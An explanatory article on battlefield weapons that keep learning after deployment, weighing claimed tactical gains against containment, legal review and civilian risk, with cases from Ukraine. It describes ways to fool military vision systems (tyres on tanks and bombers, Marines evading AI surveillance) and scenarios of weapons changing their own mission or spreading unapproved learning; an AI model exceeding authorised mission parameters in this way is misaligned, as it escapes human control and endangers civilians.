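# Military AI that learns on the battlefield: the claimed advantage and the containment risk

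## What does it mean for a weapon to learn on the battlefield?

In-field learning means that a weapon's software changes during operations in response to what its sensors detect, without a person approving each change. Legal writers call this in situ learning, while engineers mostly call it online or continual learning. The weapons are drones, ground robots and other combat machines that run on artificial intelligence (AI). A broader term, adaptive soldier system, covers any combat machine, or any equipment that supports a soldier, whose software changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters.

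Some military thinkers want weapons that learn on the battlefield because the enemy keeps changing. Others hold that nobody can predict, test or contain a self-changing weapon well enough to make it acceptable. People who argue about "learning weapons" often have different machines in mind. How much the two camps disagree depends on which part of the software changes and who checks the change before it takes effect.

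### Training, and what happens when it continues

Suppose a drone uses a camera to find tanks. Its recognition software is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These start out random, so the output is worthless. In the simplest kind of training, engineers feed in a picture, compare the network's answer with the right one, compute a penalty (the loss), and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough pictures, the network can tell tanks from tractors. Nobody has written down what a tank looks like, and whatever rule the network uses is stored in the weights.

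Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the goal of learning from observation like this:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\,x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

For the drone, $\theta$ is the settings, $f_\theta$ the network, $x_{\text{in}}$ a picture, $x_{\text{tar}}$ the right answer, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, and $\mathcal{D}$ the range of pictures that the training examples come from. The goal is to find the settings that make the average loss over $\mathcal{D}$ as small as possible. This does not guarantee a small loss on pictures from outside $\mathcal{D}$.

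Training normally stops when the model ships. From then on, as Dupoux and colleagues put it, AI models learn "essentially nothing", and if the world no longer matches the training data, human experts have to rebuild the model with new data. A bigger training set doesn't cure this, they argue, because real life always contains cases that no one collected and because it keeps changing. (In a war, somebody on the other side is changing it on purpose.)

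If training continues after deployment, the arithmetic can stay the same. The drone takes in a new example, computes a loss and adjusts its settings, and it may give a different answer the next time it meets the same picture. The conditions for learning do change. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026), a design proposal for machines that learn after deployment, describes a setting in which nobody selects the examples or balances the categories, and the machine has only the computing power it carries. In the laboratory, a person can also supply the right answer, $x_{\text{tar}}$. Over a battlefield, the drone has to get a substitute from somewhere else, perhaps an operator's correction, a second sensor, or whether the thing it hit caught fire, and it learns as efficiently from a wrong substitute as from a correct one.

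Continued training also makes a model's certification out of date. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which deals with language models that update their own weights, ranks loss of certification above computing time as the main drawback of continual learning. Benchmark reports, integration tests and outside sign-offs all apply to one specific set of weights. Once the weights change, those documents describe a model that is no longer in use.

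### One drone, six degrees of adaptation

McKee and Colclough (2025), in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a post by two US Army officers on the law forum Articles of War, recount a scenario from a symposium on future warfare. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and friendly sensors stop recognising them as military objectives. Suppose the drone meets those tanks. What follows depends on how much of the drone can change, and the possibilities form a ladder:

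1. Frozen model. The internal settings do not change while the drone is in use. It misses the tanks today and will miss them tomorrow.
2. Gated update. The footage goes back to base, where people label it, retrain the model, test the new version and approve it before any drone receives it. Thursday's drone differs from Tuesday's, but it did not change itself.
3. Adjustment within fixed bounds. In flight, the software corrects for a crosswind, a worn motor or glare on the lens, inside limits that engineers set and tested beforehand. What counts as a tank stays the same.
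4. In-field learning of target recognition or tactics. The drone's own settings shift until tyre-covered shapes register as tanks, or until it approaches from behind because that has worked better. Nobody has approved the change.
5. Fleet learning. The drone passes what it learned to the others, and forty machines that never met a tyre-covered tank now treat one as a target.
6. Change of the mission itself. Learning reaches the mission parameters, meaning the targets, area, duration and number of attacks that a human authorised. A drone sent against tanks in one valley starts on fuel trucks in the next, because tanks without fuel stop moving.

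Updating a weapon faster does not move it up this ladder. McKee and Colclough want armies to update AI targeting in the field quickly, sometimes within hours, but in their account people make the updates. These are gated updates as long as someone tests and approves each new version.

A system with frozen settings can still change its behaviour. The *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* design freezes the parts that sense, reason and act, and stores everything new in a separate memory, with one "capsule" for each competence. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports tests of language-model agents that learn from feedback in deployment while their weights stay frozen. Changes to prompts, reference material and approval rules can also alter a system's behaviour. So a manufacturer could truthfully describe the drone's network as frozen while the drone learns about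 tyres and stores what it learns in a separate memory. That drone still belongs with the in-field learners, because the test is whether its treatment of targets can change without a person's approval, wherever in the software the change is stored.

Clinical trials offer a working example of fixed bounds on learning. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends that algorithms in trials learn as they go, under update rules written in advance and with guarantees of stability. It also advises researchers not to intervene during the study, because doing so would compromise the results. In one pilot study, MiWaves, the designers chose a simple statistical model whose updates follow an exact formula, which avoided the convergence problems of more complex methods. In this approach, people approve the update rule but not each individual change. Whether that would be acceptable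 in a weapon depends on what the rule can change. Target recognition is harder to bound than correction for wind. *In-Cell Learning* includes a proof that training cannot leave a set fixed beforehand, but a limit on numerical settings does not automatically limit behaviour. A small shift in recognition settings can be enough to change the response to a particular vehicle from "ignore" to "attack".

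### Learning and autonomy are separate scales

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It doesn't need AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, counts mines as autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A mine explodes when someone steps on it, and it never learns. By contrast, a drone could retrain its own recognition model every few minutes while an operator confirms each shot. That drone would have little autonomy even though it keeps learning.

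Drones provide a more recent example than the mine. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an article in Homeland Security Newswire by the Islamabad-based researcher Ayeza Areej, discusses a June 2026 report that ten Ukrainian drones, cut off from their communications link, found and attacked targets using onboard AI alone. Areej states explicitly that the AI was not adapting to battlefield data. By that account, the drones were highly autonomous but did not learn in the field.

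Autonomy also varies within a single machine. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats it as a sliding scale that applies separately to each function, so a weapon might track a target by itself after a human has picked it out. The paper argues for keeping learning out of the basic definition of an autonomous weapon, because including it largely prejudges the debate about these weapons. Its main example is a 2022 definition by the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, which requires a weapon to be able to change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood conclude that any weapon meeting this definition would be illegal. That reading seems too harsh, because many machines with a memory change their internal states, and the definition says only that a weapon "may also" change the rules it runs on. Even so, learning is better left out of the basic definition. Limiting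 concern to extreme cases is also a mistake. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) objects to definitions that cover only weapons whose abilities grow beyond human expectations, such as China's "evolution" criterion, because they exempt most fielded systems from oversight.

Civilian engineers already separate the two scales. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026), which covers software that runs communications networks, rates adaptability on a separate axis. It reserves the higher levels for systems that update themselves from operational data and also check each update for regression, meaning damage to something that used to work. The ladder for weapons measures only how much can change, regardless of how well the changes are supervised,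 so a high place on it is not a sign of quality.

### Better aim or different behaviour

Legal scholars who study how states might approve learning weapons distinguish optimising from modifying. Optimising means getting better at a fixed goal. In their example, a weapon whose task is to locate and shoot targets learns to hit moving ones by firing slightly ahead of them, with the direction and timing of the shot depending on the target's distance and speed. The output is still "locate and shoot". Modifying is a more extensive change that goes beyond efficiency and alters what the weapon does.

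Robotics already has something close to the benign half of this. *Self-Adaptive Learning and Model Predictive Control for Tracking Unknown Dynamics* (2026) presents a method for a robot to predict and follow a target whose movement pattern is unknown and may switch without warning, even adversarially. The robot learns through expert algorithms, which generally shift their reliance towards whichever predictor has recently done best. A planner then uses the prediction to choose the robot's movements over a short horizon. The robot gets better at following the target, but its task stays the same.

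Learning can be harmful even when the goal is fixed, so the scholars add that improvement counts as mere optimisation only if it does not raise the risk of unlawful behaviour. For example, a locate-and-shoot weapon might learn that it hits more often when it fires at targets standing closer to civilians than its reviewers had assumed. The scholars would call for a new legal review even though the goal had stayed the same and the hit rate had risen.

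The line is hard to draw for the tyre-covered tanks. The drone's goal is still to destroy tanks, so learning to recognise them under tyres looks like optimisation. But the drone will now attack a wider set of objects, which may include a farm trailer loaded with tyres. The distinction works well for aiming, but for recognition somebody has to find out what else the drone will mistake for a tank under the new settings, and knowing that its goal hasn't changed doesn't help with that.

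### Dual-use and containment

Writers on military AI use "dual-use" in two senses. The more common one refers to technology that both civilians and armed forces use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that the gap between civilian and military uses is unusually small in modern AI, so armed forces can easily repurpose civilian advances. Their list of military systems includes Defense Llama, a command and targeting aid from Scale AI named after Meta's Llama language model. By the same reasoning, a method that helps a warehouse robot cope with a new floor plan could end up in an armed ground robot.

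When a weapon learns in the other sense, the updating that lets the drone recognise a disguised tank could also lead it, in a case Areej imagines, to mistake a civilian vehicle for a military target after adapting to new data. Engineers cannot remove this risk and keep the full benefit of updating. They can only limit what the updating can change, or check the results. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* attributes the problem to adaptation without enough control over regression, scope and recovery, and a military user would have to supply those controls.

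This control is called containment, which means keeping a weapon's behaviour, place, duration and spread within limits that people set, and being able to stop it. The ICRC asks for limits on the type of target and on the duration, scale and area of operation, together with supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon or make it destroy itself. A United Nations group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) has negotiated along similar lines. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft, adds that a weapon should not be able to alter its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. According to United Nations transcripts, the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, shortly after Türkiye stated its reading that the final wording still permits autonomous functions within parameters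 that a human has already authorised. The draft's wording on parameters plainly covers the top of the ladder. It is much less clear whether it covers a drone that stays in its assigned valley and still targets only tanks, but has changed how it identifies a tank.

Recalling an ordinary weapon means getting the machine back or switching it off. Recalling a weapon that learns also means getting back what it learned. If engineers froze the model, they know which version every drone carries and can replace it. If forty drones have each learned separately, there are forty versions to inspect, and if the drones have shared what they learned, grounding the one that learned it first does nothing about the other thirty-nine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI, describes a more drastic case in which copies of an AI agent keep acting after the original is recalled or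 destroyed, some of them on captured or allied devices. A quadcopter does not copy itself, but what it has passed on to other drones also remains in use after it is gone.

An enemy who captures a drone also gets its model and, if able to run it, can keep testing disguises against it. If the model is frozen, the owner knows what the enemy has and can respond with a gated update, but if the model has been learning in the field, the owner may not know exactly what was captured.

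### The two positions

People who want weapons to learn on the battlefield argue that the enemy adapts. No training set can capture everything a mission will present, and an opponent who finds a trick that works will use it until it stops working. Nicholas Waytowich, a scientist at the US Army's research laboratory, told the defence news site Warrior Maven that the aim is AI that "does not break down when it encounters a new situation" and that adapts to the soldier. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), argues more generally that a deployed system that still receives feedback should never stop learning, because it will meet sequences of events that no finite training phase contained. An article on The Runway, an Australian air force site, raises the concern that present AI rules may slow the adoption of fast-changing technology. Faster updating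 by people would meet part of the need, and it is all that McKee and Colclough ask for, but jamming can stop an update from reaching the weapon. Supporters of learning weapons do not want a machine that chooses which war to fight. They would add that a weapon that doesn't learn is not safe either, since a model trained for last month's battlefield can also hit the wrong thing.

Those who put containment first start from the commander's legal duty. Under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, a commander must judge in advance whether every strike an autonomous weapon might make would be lawful. The ICRC holds that this is possible only under strict constraints. It also holds that machine learning which changes how a weapon functions after activation prevents the user from understanding or predicting what it will do, which may make the weapon indiscriminate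 by nature. Lundgren and Wood, who do not object to autonomy itself, think that a weapon able to learn in real time and alter its own program almost certainly cannot go through the testing that lawful fielding requires. People who hold this view can accept that armies must adapt, and many would accept a gated update that arrives within hours. But they reject sending out a weapon that may no longer be the one that was tested, because civilians could be harmed before anyone learns how it differs.

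## Why would an army want a weapon that keeps learning?

The military case for in-field learning rests on four claims. Enemies invent countermeasures, so a weapon that works well today will soon work less well. A frozen model loses accuracy when conditions differ from those in its training data, and it cannot recover by itself. Jamming can cut the link that operators use to control the weapon and that engineers would use to send it a fix. And the side that adapts sooner wins more engagements. Military writers have defended all four claims, although most of them ask only for people to update weapons faster, rather than for weapons that change themselves.

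### Tyres on tanks

The tyre-covered tanks come from a symposium on law and future warfare in May 2025, which McKee and Colclough describe on Articles of War. Lawyers and technical experts there discussed a scenario in which the disguise forces an army to update its autonomous targeting software. They then asked how anyone could keep up with an enemy that kept changing its disguises just as quickly. Since an army may need such updates within hours, McKee and Colclough devote most of the post to how lawyers could review weapons at that pace.

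Russia had already tried something similar with aircraft. In autumn 2023, satellite images showed tyres on top of bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models that can recognise a plane from above have difficulty once there are tyres on its wings, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). Some missiles similarly find their targets by comparing infrared images with a stored library. Radio jamming does not affect infrared sensors, so the defender has to change how the target looks to them instead.

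Moore complained that retraining took too long. If it takes six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and fool the model again. Moore wanted people in the field to be able to label new images and send them off to retrain the model. That would still be a gated update if someone tested the retrained model before it was used.

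### How a frozen model goes out of date

West, Keene and two co-authors, a group that includes two lieutenant colonels, make the technical argument in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, published in an Australian Army journal. They point out that military training data rarely represent the place where the model will be used, because the data may be scarce, degraded or deliberately misleading. They cite an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting, hiding under cardboard boxes and walking in single file. The training data contained nobody who moved like that, so the software did not recognise the Marines as human. West and colleagues think the trick would have failed on later days if someone had retrained the model on the missed detections. That is plausible, but the exercise did not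 test it.

Weather and surroundings can cause the same trouble without enemy action. Kallenborn, who studies drone swarms, observes in *Swords and Shields* that a weapon may recognise a tank in the open on a sunny day but fail in fog or snow, or when a building hides part of the tank. Kallenborn suspects that this unreliability favours the defender, who has more control over the ground and can arrange it to confuse the attacker's machines. If so, an attacking army has the most to gain from weapons that can learn unfamiliar ground.

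Countermeasures also defeat weapons that contain no AI. Patt (2024), in *Too Critical to Fail*, told a US congressional subcommittee that a new weapon in Ukraine has about two weeks of peak efficiency before countermeasures appear. The Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it and 6% six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their electronic warfare. Patt credits these figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by the Washington Post, whose report the Sun Journal also carried, likewise found that the shell's success rate fell below 10%, but over a period of months. The difference affects how quickly an army would need to respond.

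An army can also reduce the damage in advance. Kallenborn hopes that military systems will use several sensors, so that fooling one is not enough. Tyres might have little effect on a drone that also measured heat or detected metal. West and colleagues call this robustness, the ability to keep functioning under disturbance. They distinguish it from adaptability, which requires the system to change in response to what the enemy does. Robustness limits how far performance falls when a new trick appears, but it does not restore performance if the trick works anyway.

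### When the link goes down

A gated update works only if it can reach the weapon. In a NATO exercise that West and colleagues describe, jamming disabled the main radio control links of a unit of robotic vehicles. Technicians installed other communications modules overnight, some using different radio frequencies and one using light, in time for the next day's mission. They could do that because they had the vehicles in front of them, whereas a machine deep in enemy territory has to operate with the software it already carries.

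Jamming is often a better argument for autonomy than for learning. A drone that loses its operator can still find and attack a target with a frozen model. Learning helps only if the drone stays out of contact long enough for the enemy to change something. A drone that flies for half an hour and comes home can receive an update by cable, but a ground robot guarding a cut-off position for three weeks cannot. Learning is harder to justify for an attack drone that explodes on its target, because the drone destroys whatever it has learned along with itself. It can help the next drone only if it transmits what it learned before it explodes, and the jamming that blocks an engineer's update can block that transmission too.

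Electronic warfare provides a case in which even a perfect link to the engineers might be too slow. A Chinese military article, which a translation site summarises in Chinascope's *People’s Daily: AI Revolutionizes Electronic Warfare*, criticises older systems for identifying enemy radars from a preset library. They can take hours to analyse an unfamiliar signal, and the article claims that systems which learn autonomously can do it in real time. A pilot whose aircraft has just been picked out by a strange radar does not have hours. Air forces do already send fresh threat libraries to aircraft in or near the theatre of war, as West and colleagues note, but a library helps only against radars that somebody has already recorded. (A frozen model might also manage the job, if its training had covered enough kinds of signal for it to make sense of a new one.)

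### Does the faster side win?

West and colleagues start from the principle that adapting faster gives a side an operational advantage. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian major general, applies the same idea to Ukraine in *Adaptation War* (2025), a report for the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank. He describes Russia and Ukraine as trying to learn faster than each other as well as wear down each other's forces. Ryan refers to the best-known model of this contest, by the American colonel John Boyd, who described fighting as a repeated loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A side that completes the loop sooner can act while its opponent is still responding to an earlier situation.

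The scholar Theo Farrell, quoted in Ryan's *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions* for the Lowy Institute, argues that armies never start a war with the right equipment, so adapting quickly can be decisive. The Egmont Institute's *Beyond Lessons Learned*, on the Russian armed forces, describes modern warfare as a competition between learning systems. In one of the few numerical comparisons, Patt reports that Ukrainian units that can reprogram their own drones reach about 50% efficiency, while those that depend on companies and longer supply chains struggle to reach 20%. This is evidence that speed helps, although units with their own programmers may have had other advantages. In all these accounts, however, soldiers, engineers and institutions do most of the learning.

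An article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), made a bolder claim about AI combat systems that "learn, grow, and evolve", according to The New York Sun's *Communist China Sets Sights on Dominating AI Battlefield*. The PLA Daily article predicted that whichever system evolved faster would win, and that its advantage would compound as the war went on. Defense One (2025) reports that more recent PLA commentators also expect AI to bring "real-time battlefield adaptation" through repeated feedback.

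If an early lead compounded, saving a few hours at the start of a war could be very valuable. But early leads have not clearly compounded in Ukraine. In the Kyiv Post's *‘Ukraine Effect’ Stress-Testing US Defense Procurement*, US congressman Rob Wittman argues that any edge there is temporary because Russia is learning too. Ryan likewise describes the Russians as fast followers where they are not innovators. The PLA Daily article also gives a reason for doubt. It proposes misleading the enemy's AI and hindering its evolution, and an army that fields learning weapons should expect the enemy to try the same.

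### What a faster update is worth

A small model shows how much speed might matter. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements. Suppose that a drone hits its target with probability 0.7. When the enemy changes tactics, the probability drops to 0.3, and it stays there until an update restores it to 0.7. If the enemy changes tactics every $T$ days and each update takes $d$ days, the drone spends a fraction $d/T$ of its time at the lower level. Its average hit probability is therefore:

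$$\bar{p} = 0.7 - 0.4\,\frac{d}{T}, \qquad d \le T$$

| Enemy changes tactics every | Update takes | Average hit probability |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 days | 0.41 |
| 14 days | 1 day | 0.67 |
| 14 days | 1 hour | 0.70 |
| 2 days | 1 day | 0.50 |
| 2 days | 1 hour | 0.69 |

Against an enemy who changes tactics every two weeks, cutting the delay from ten days to one raises the average by about 0.26. Cutting it further to an hour adds less than 0.03. People could achieve the larger gain with gated updates. West and colleagues want a system that can produce, test and deliver an update within 24 to 72 hours. It would have simulators near the front for testing, and commanders would approve limits on the changes in advance. They regard adaptation during contact with the enemy as "unrealistic with current technology".

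If the enemy instead changes tactics every two days, cutting the update time from a day to an hour raises the drone's average from 0.50 to 0.69. An update that took 72 hours would always arrive after the enemy had changed tactics again, so the drone would stay at 0.3.

The case for in-field learning therefore depends on what it adds to fast gated updates. A learning weapon can easily look good when compared with a model that nobody has updated for months. In Moore's example, a drone with the model's numbers would spend six months at 0.3 and one day at 0.7, for an average of about 0.30, but an army could avoid this by retraining faster. Ryan estimates that unit tactics in Ukraine change every one to two weeks, while drone units often update software daily, which would put that war nearer the fortnightly rows of the table. If tactics changed weekly, cutting the update delay from a day to an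 hour would raise the average by about 0.05.

Supporters of learning weapons can reasonably reply that long-run averages hide poor performance on the most important day. An enemy with a new disguise has good reason to save it for the morning of an offensive. Over the next 24 hours, a drone that needs a day to recover has an average hit probability of 0.30, compared with 0.68 for one that needs an hour. The slower drone will do well for the rest of the fortnight, but the battle may be over by the evening. Better sensors would help both drones. If they kept the hit probability from falling below 0.6, the drone updated daily would average 0.65 and the one updated hourly 0.70, even against an enemy who changed tactics every two days.

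The one-hour results assume that the weapon learns the right lesson at once. If it sometimes learns nothing useful, its hit rate stays at 0.3 until the enemy's next change. It would then have to learn correctly about 93% of the time to match a reliable one-day gated update if the enemy changes fortnightly, or 51% of the time if the enemy changes every two days. An army could also let the weapon learn and send a tested update a day later, which would lower these percentages. The calculation still favors learning, because a wrong lesson can push the hit rate below 0.3 and the model leaves out what else the drone hits. The model also leaves out the possibility that an enemy who sees a disguise fail within an hour will try the next one sooner.

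### Could a weapon learn to spare civilians?

There is also a humanitarian argument for learning. A model that no longer matches its surroundings may attack civilian vehicles as well as miss tanks, and if it is frozen, it will repeat the mistake until someone corrects it. William Boothby, a scholar of weapons law, thought it would seem legally and ethically acceptable for a weapon to learn to detect civilians and other protected people or objects more reliably. A weapon that learned to loosen limits based on the law of targeting would not be acceptable. For cases between these extremes, Boothby wanted testing to establish how the learning process is limited and whether all its possible results would comply with the law.

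The hit rate alone does not show whether the drone has learned well or badly. Suppose the drone gives every vehicle a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles a tank, and attacks anything above 0.9. Tanks covered with tyres score only 0.6, and so do some tractors. If the drone lowered its threshold to 0.5, it would hit the tanks again, but it would also hit those tractors and endanger the farmers using them. If it learned to look for gun barrels instead, the tanks' scores would rise and the tractors' would fall, so it would hit the tanks again without attacking the farmers.

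The drone needs reliable information about its mistakes to select the second change, and mistakes involving civilians are hard to observe from the air. A missed tank may keep moving or fire back, but a burning tractor may look much like a burning military vehicle on camera, and often nobody at the scene can send a correction. So a weapon that learns from its own attacks could easily get better at destroying tanks without getting better at sparing civilians. People who examine the footage later are more likely to catch the error, and they can send what they learn to the whole fleet as a gated update. In-field learning would save lives only where it corrected such mistakes reliably and before that update could arrive.

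One compromise would let the weapon learn by itself only when to hold fire, and require a person's approval before it attacks anything new. The risk to civilians from a wrong lesson would be much smaller, although an enemy might teach the weapon to ignore real targets. This would fit Boothby's example well, but it would not solve the problem of the tyre-covered tanks, because there the drone has to start attacking something it had been leaving alone.

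## What has combat shown so far?

Analysts and journalists have described some of the AI weapons used in Ukraine and the Middle East in detail. Those weapons appear to have run on frozen models, which people trained beforehand and sometimes replaced with better ones. Some chose their own targets, but none of the accounts shows a weapon learning in the field. The table places the main cases on the ladder of adaptation and lists separately who picked the target.

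| Case | Who picks the target | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian drones with final-approach guidance | A pilot | Frozen model, with steering corrected in flight |
| Russian V2U attack drone | Software | Frozen model |
| Ukrainian "Terminator" test, 2024 | Software, inside an assigned area | Frozen model |
| Strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | People chose the station, software the aim point | Frozen model |
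| US Maven targeting system, Iran, 2026 | People, with help from software | Frozen model, upgraded by people |
| Radio of the Vector reconnaissance drone | The drone does not attack | Adjustment within fixed bounds |
| Ukraine's retrained recognition models | Usually a pilot | Gated update |

The label "frozen model" is partly an inference. Areej's article in Homeland Security Newswire rules out learning for the Zaporizhzhia drone and the ten "Terminator" drones. For the V2U and Maven, the label means only that these accounts mention no learning.

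### Steering the last kilometre

Most drones in Ukraine are small, cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the onboard camera. Russian units often guard valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot can lose control of the drone just before it hits. Final-approach guidance is meant to solve this. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a widely used system called the VGI-9. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and locks on to it from outside the jammer's range. Software then flies the final descent. If the radio link still works, the pilot can adjust the drone's course towards thinner armour.

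A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law does much the same. One algorithm follows the target across the video image, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The drone uses these calculations to keep track of where the truck is, but it doesn't learn anything new about trucks from them.

CSIS reports that AI guidance raises the share of successful strikes from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. Breaking Defense (2025) and a Carnegie Endowment study, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), repeat the claim, but all three sources rest on one estimate. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, based the CSIS study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of which sell the guidance modules. Interviews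 are a reasonable way to find out what people at the front believe, but they aren't a controlled trial. A strike also counts as successful if it lands within a "reasonable radius", which may leave a tank damaged but not destroyed.

The size of the gain depends on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeed 10% to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots usually manage 30% to 50%. If guidance does raise the success rate to 70% to 80%, it makes an ordinary pilot roughly five to eight times as effective and a very good one 1.4 to 2.7 times. Much of the benefit would then come from replacing skill, which fits CSIS's finding that soldiers can learn to use such systems in half an hour to a day. CSIS also reports that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is probably the same estimate in another form, since success rates of 12% and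 75% work out to about eight and 1.3 drones per hit.

Even if the true gain is half as large, armies achieved it with frozen models. This supports the view that jamming is a stronger reason for autonomy than for learning.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The V2U, a Russian attack drone, uses an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, to fly and select targets, according to Ukraine's military intelligence agency, cited in International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. It navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored photographs of the terrain, so jamming satellite navigation does not stop it. When snow or shelling changes the ground, someone has to load new photographs. The drone also carries an Intel wireless adapter, so it may be able to communicate with an operator. The drones that Ukrainian investigators found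 without antennas were Molniyas, a different type.

Ukraine's "Terminator" drones became public in June 2026, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places their test near the town of Chasiv Yar in around mid-2024. The fullest account is Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, which draws on reporting by New Scientist. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy, programmed to destroy whatever their recognition software found in a set area. Operators had no video and could not intervene. The unit then sent piloted drones to check the results.

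Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whose company builds drones, described the test to New Scientist at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Glavcom reports that the drones killed several soldiers and destroyed a truck, while Small Wars Journal reports two soldiers killed. The account may be true, but it rests heavily on Kokhanovskyy's word. No video of the attack exists, and soldiers found dead later on a front line under constant fire may have been killed by something else. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the story, because he wants Ukraine to relax its ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

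The missing video also matters for learning, because Ukraine's engineers improve their software by studying footage. A drone that flies without transmitting and never returns provides no footage, so if armies come to rely on such drones, both people and AI systems may have less material to learn from.

For now, the great majority of unmanned systems in Ukraine need at least one human pilot. Steckler reports that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is still recruiting. Most AI drones still need a person to confirm the target, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which cites The New York Times, although both sides have used a small number of fully autonomous ones. Steckler writes that all unmanned systems in Ukraine require a pilot, but this seems inconsistent with events in Zaporizhzhia.

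### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Most public information about the attack comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Investigators who examined wreckage from this and other attacks found cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contacting an operator.

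The accounts differ on how autonomous the drone was. Homeland Security Newswire reports that Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded it was guided fully autonomously. In Meduza's summary, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the software picks the final target there, which in this case was probably propane tanks. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* describes the same split between operator and software.

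Both descriptions can be true. "Fully autonomous" fits the end of the flight, when nobody could steer the drone or call it off, but a person made the choice before launch. In Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, Bondar similarly notes that the Russian technology is not autonomous at every stage of an operation. Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what one calls the target. The software selected the target if that means a propane tank, but if it means the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only aimed. Somebody had already put civilians in danger by deciding to send explosives to a petrol station, whatever the software did next.

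A missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone, but as Rzeczpospolita points out, it could simply have been flying a programmed route, with no choices made by its software. The stronger evidence comes from an unencrypted computer, on which Ukrainian experts say they found terrain images and code showing what the drone had learned to recognise and attack. However, the wreckage that reporters saw came from two other drones that had failed to explode, and the people who interpreted it belong to one side of the war. Nvidia did confirm that the photographed computer was its product.

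Nobody in these accounts suggests that the drone was learning. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told reporters that it was a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects. It did not reach the tanks. According to The Insider's *В Украине впервые задокументировали гибель мирных жителей от российского дрона*, it failed to get round a building next to the station and blew up there. On that account, the three people died because of a navigation failure on a mission set by a person, and better target recognition would not have saved them.

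24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* reports that residents have since started hanging slanted plastic sheets over gas tanks to hide their shape from the drones' cameras. Soldiers have put tyres on battle tanks for the same purpose. If a later drone hit a covered gas tank, nobody on the ground could tell whether Russian engineers had retrained the model or the drones had learned to recognise covered tanks on their own.

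### How footage becomes new software

Ukraine's adaptation is much better documented, and consists of gated updates. CSIS describes the work of Avengers, a volunteer team that became part of the defence ministry's DELTA project, a battle-management system that shows units where the enemy is on a shared map. In 2022, the team trained models to identify Russian vehicles in footage from fixed roadside cameras. Then Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and their columns stopped driving past the cameras, so the models became much less useful. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appear at unfamiliar angles and sizes.

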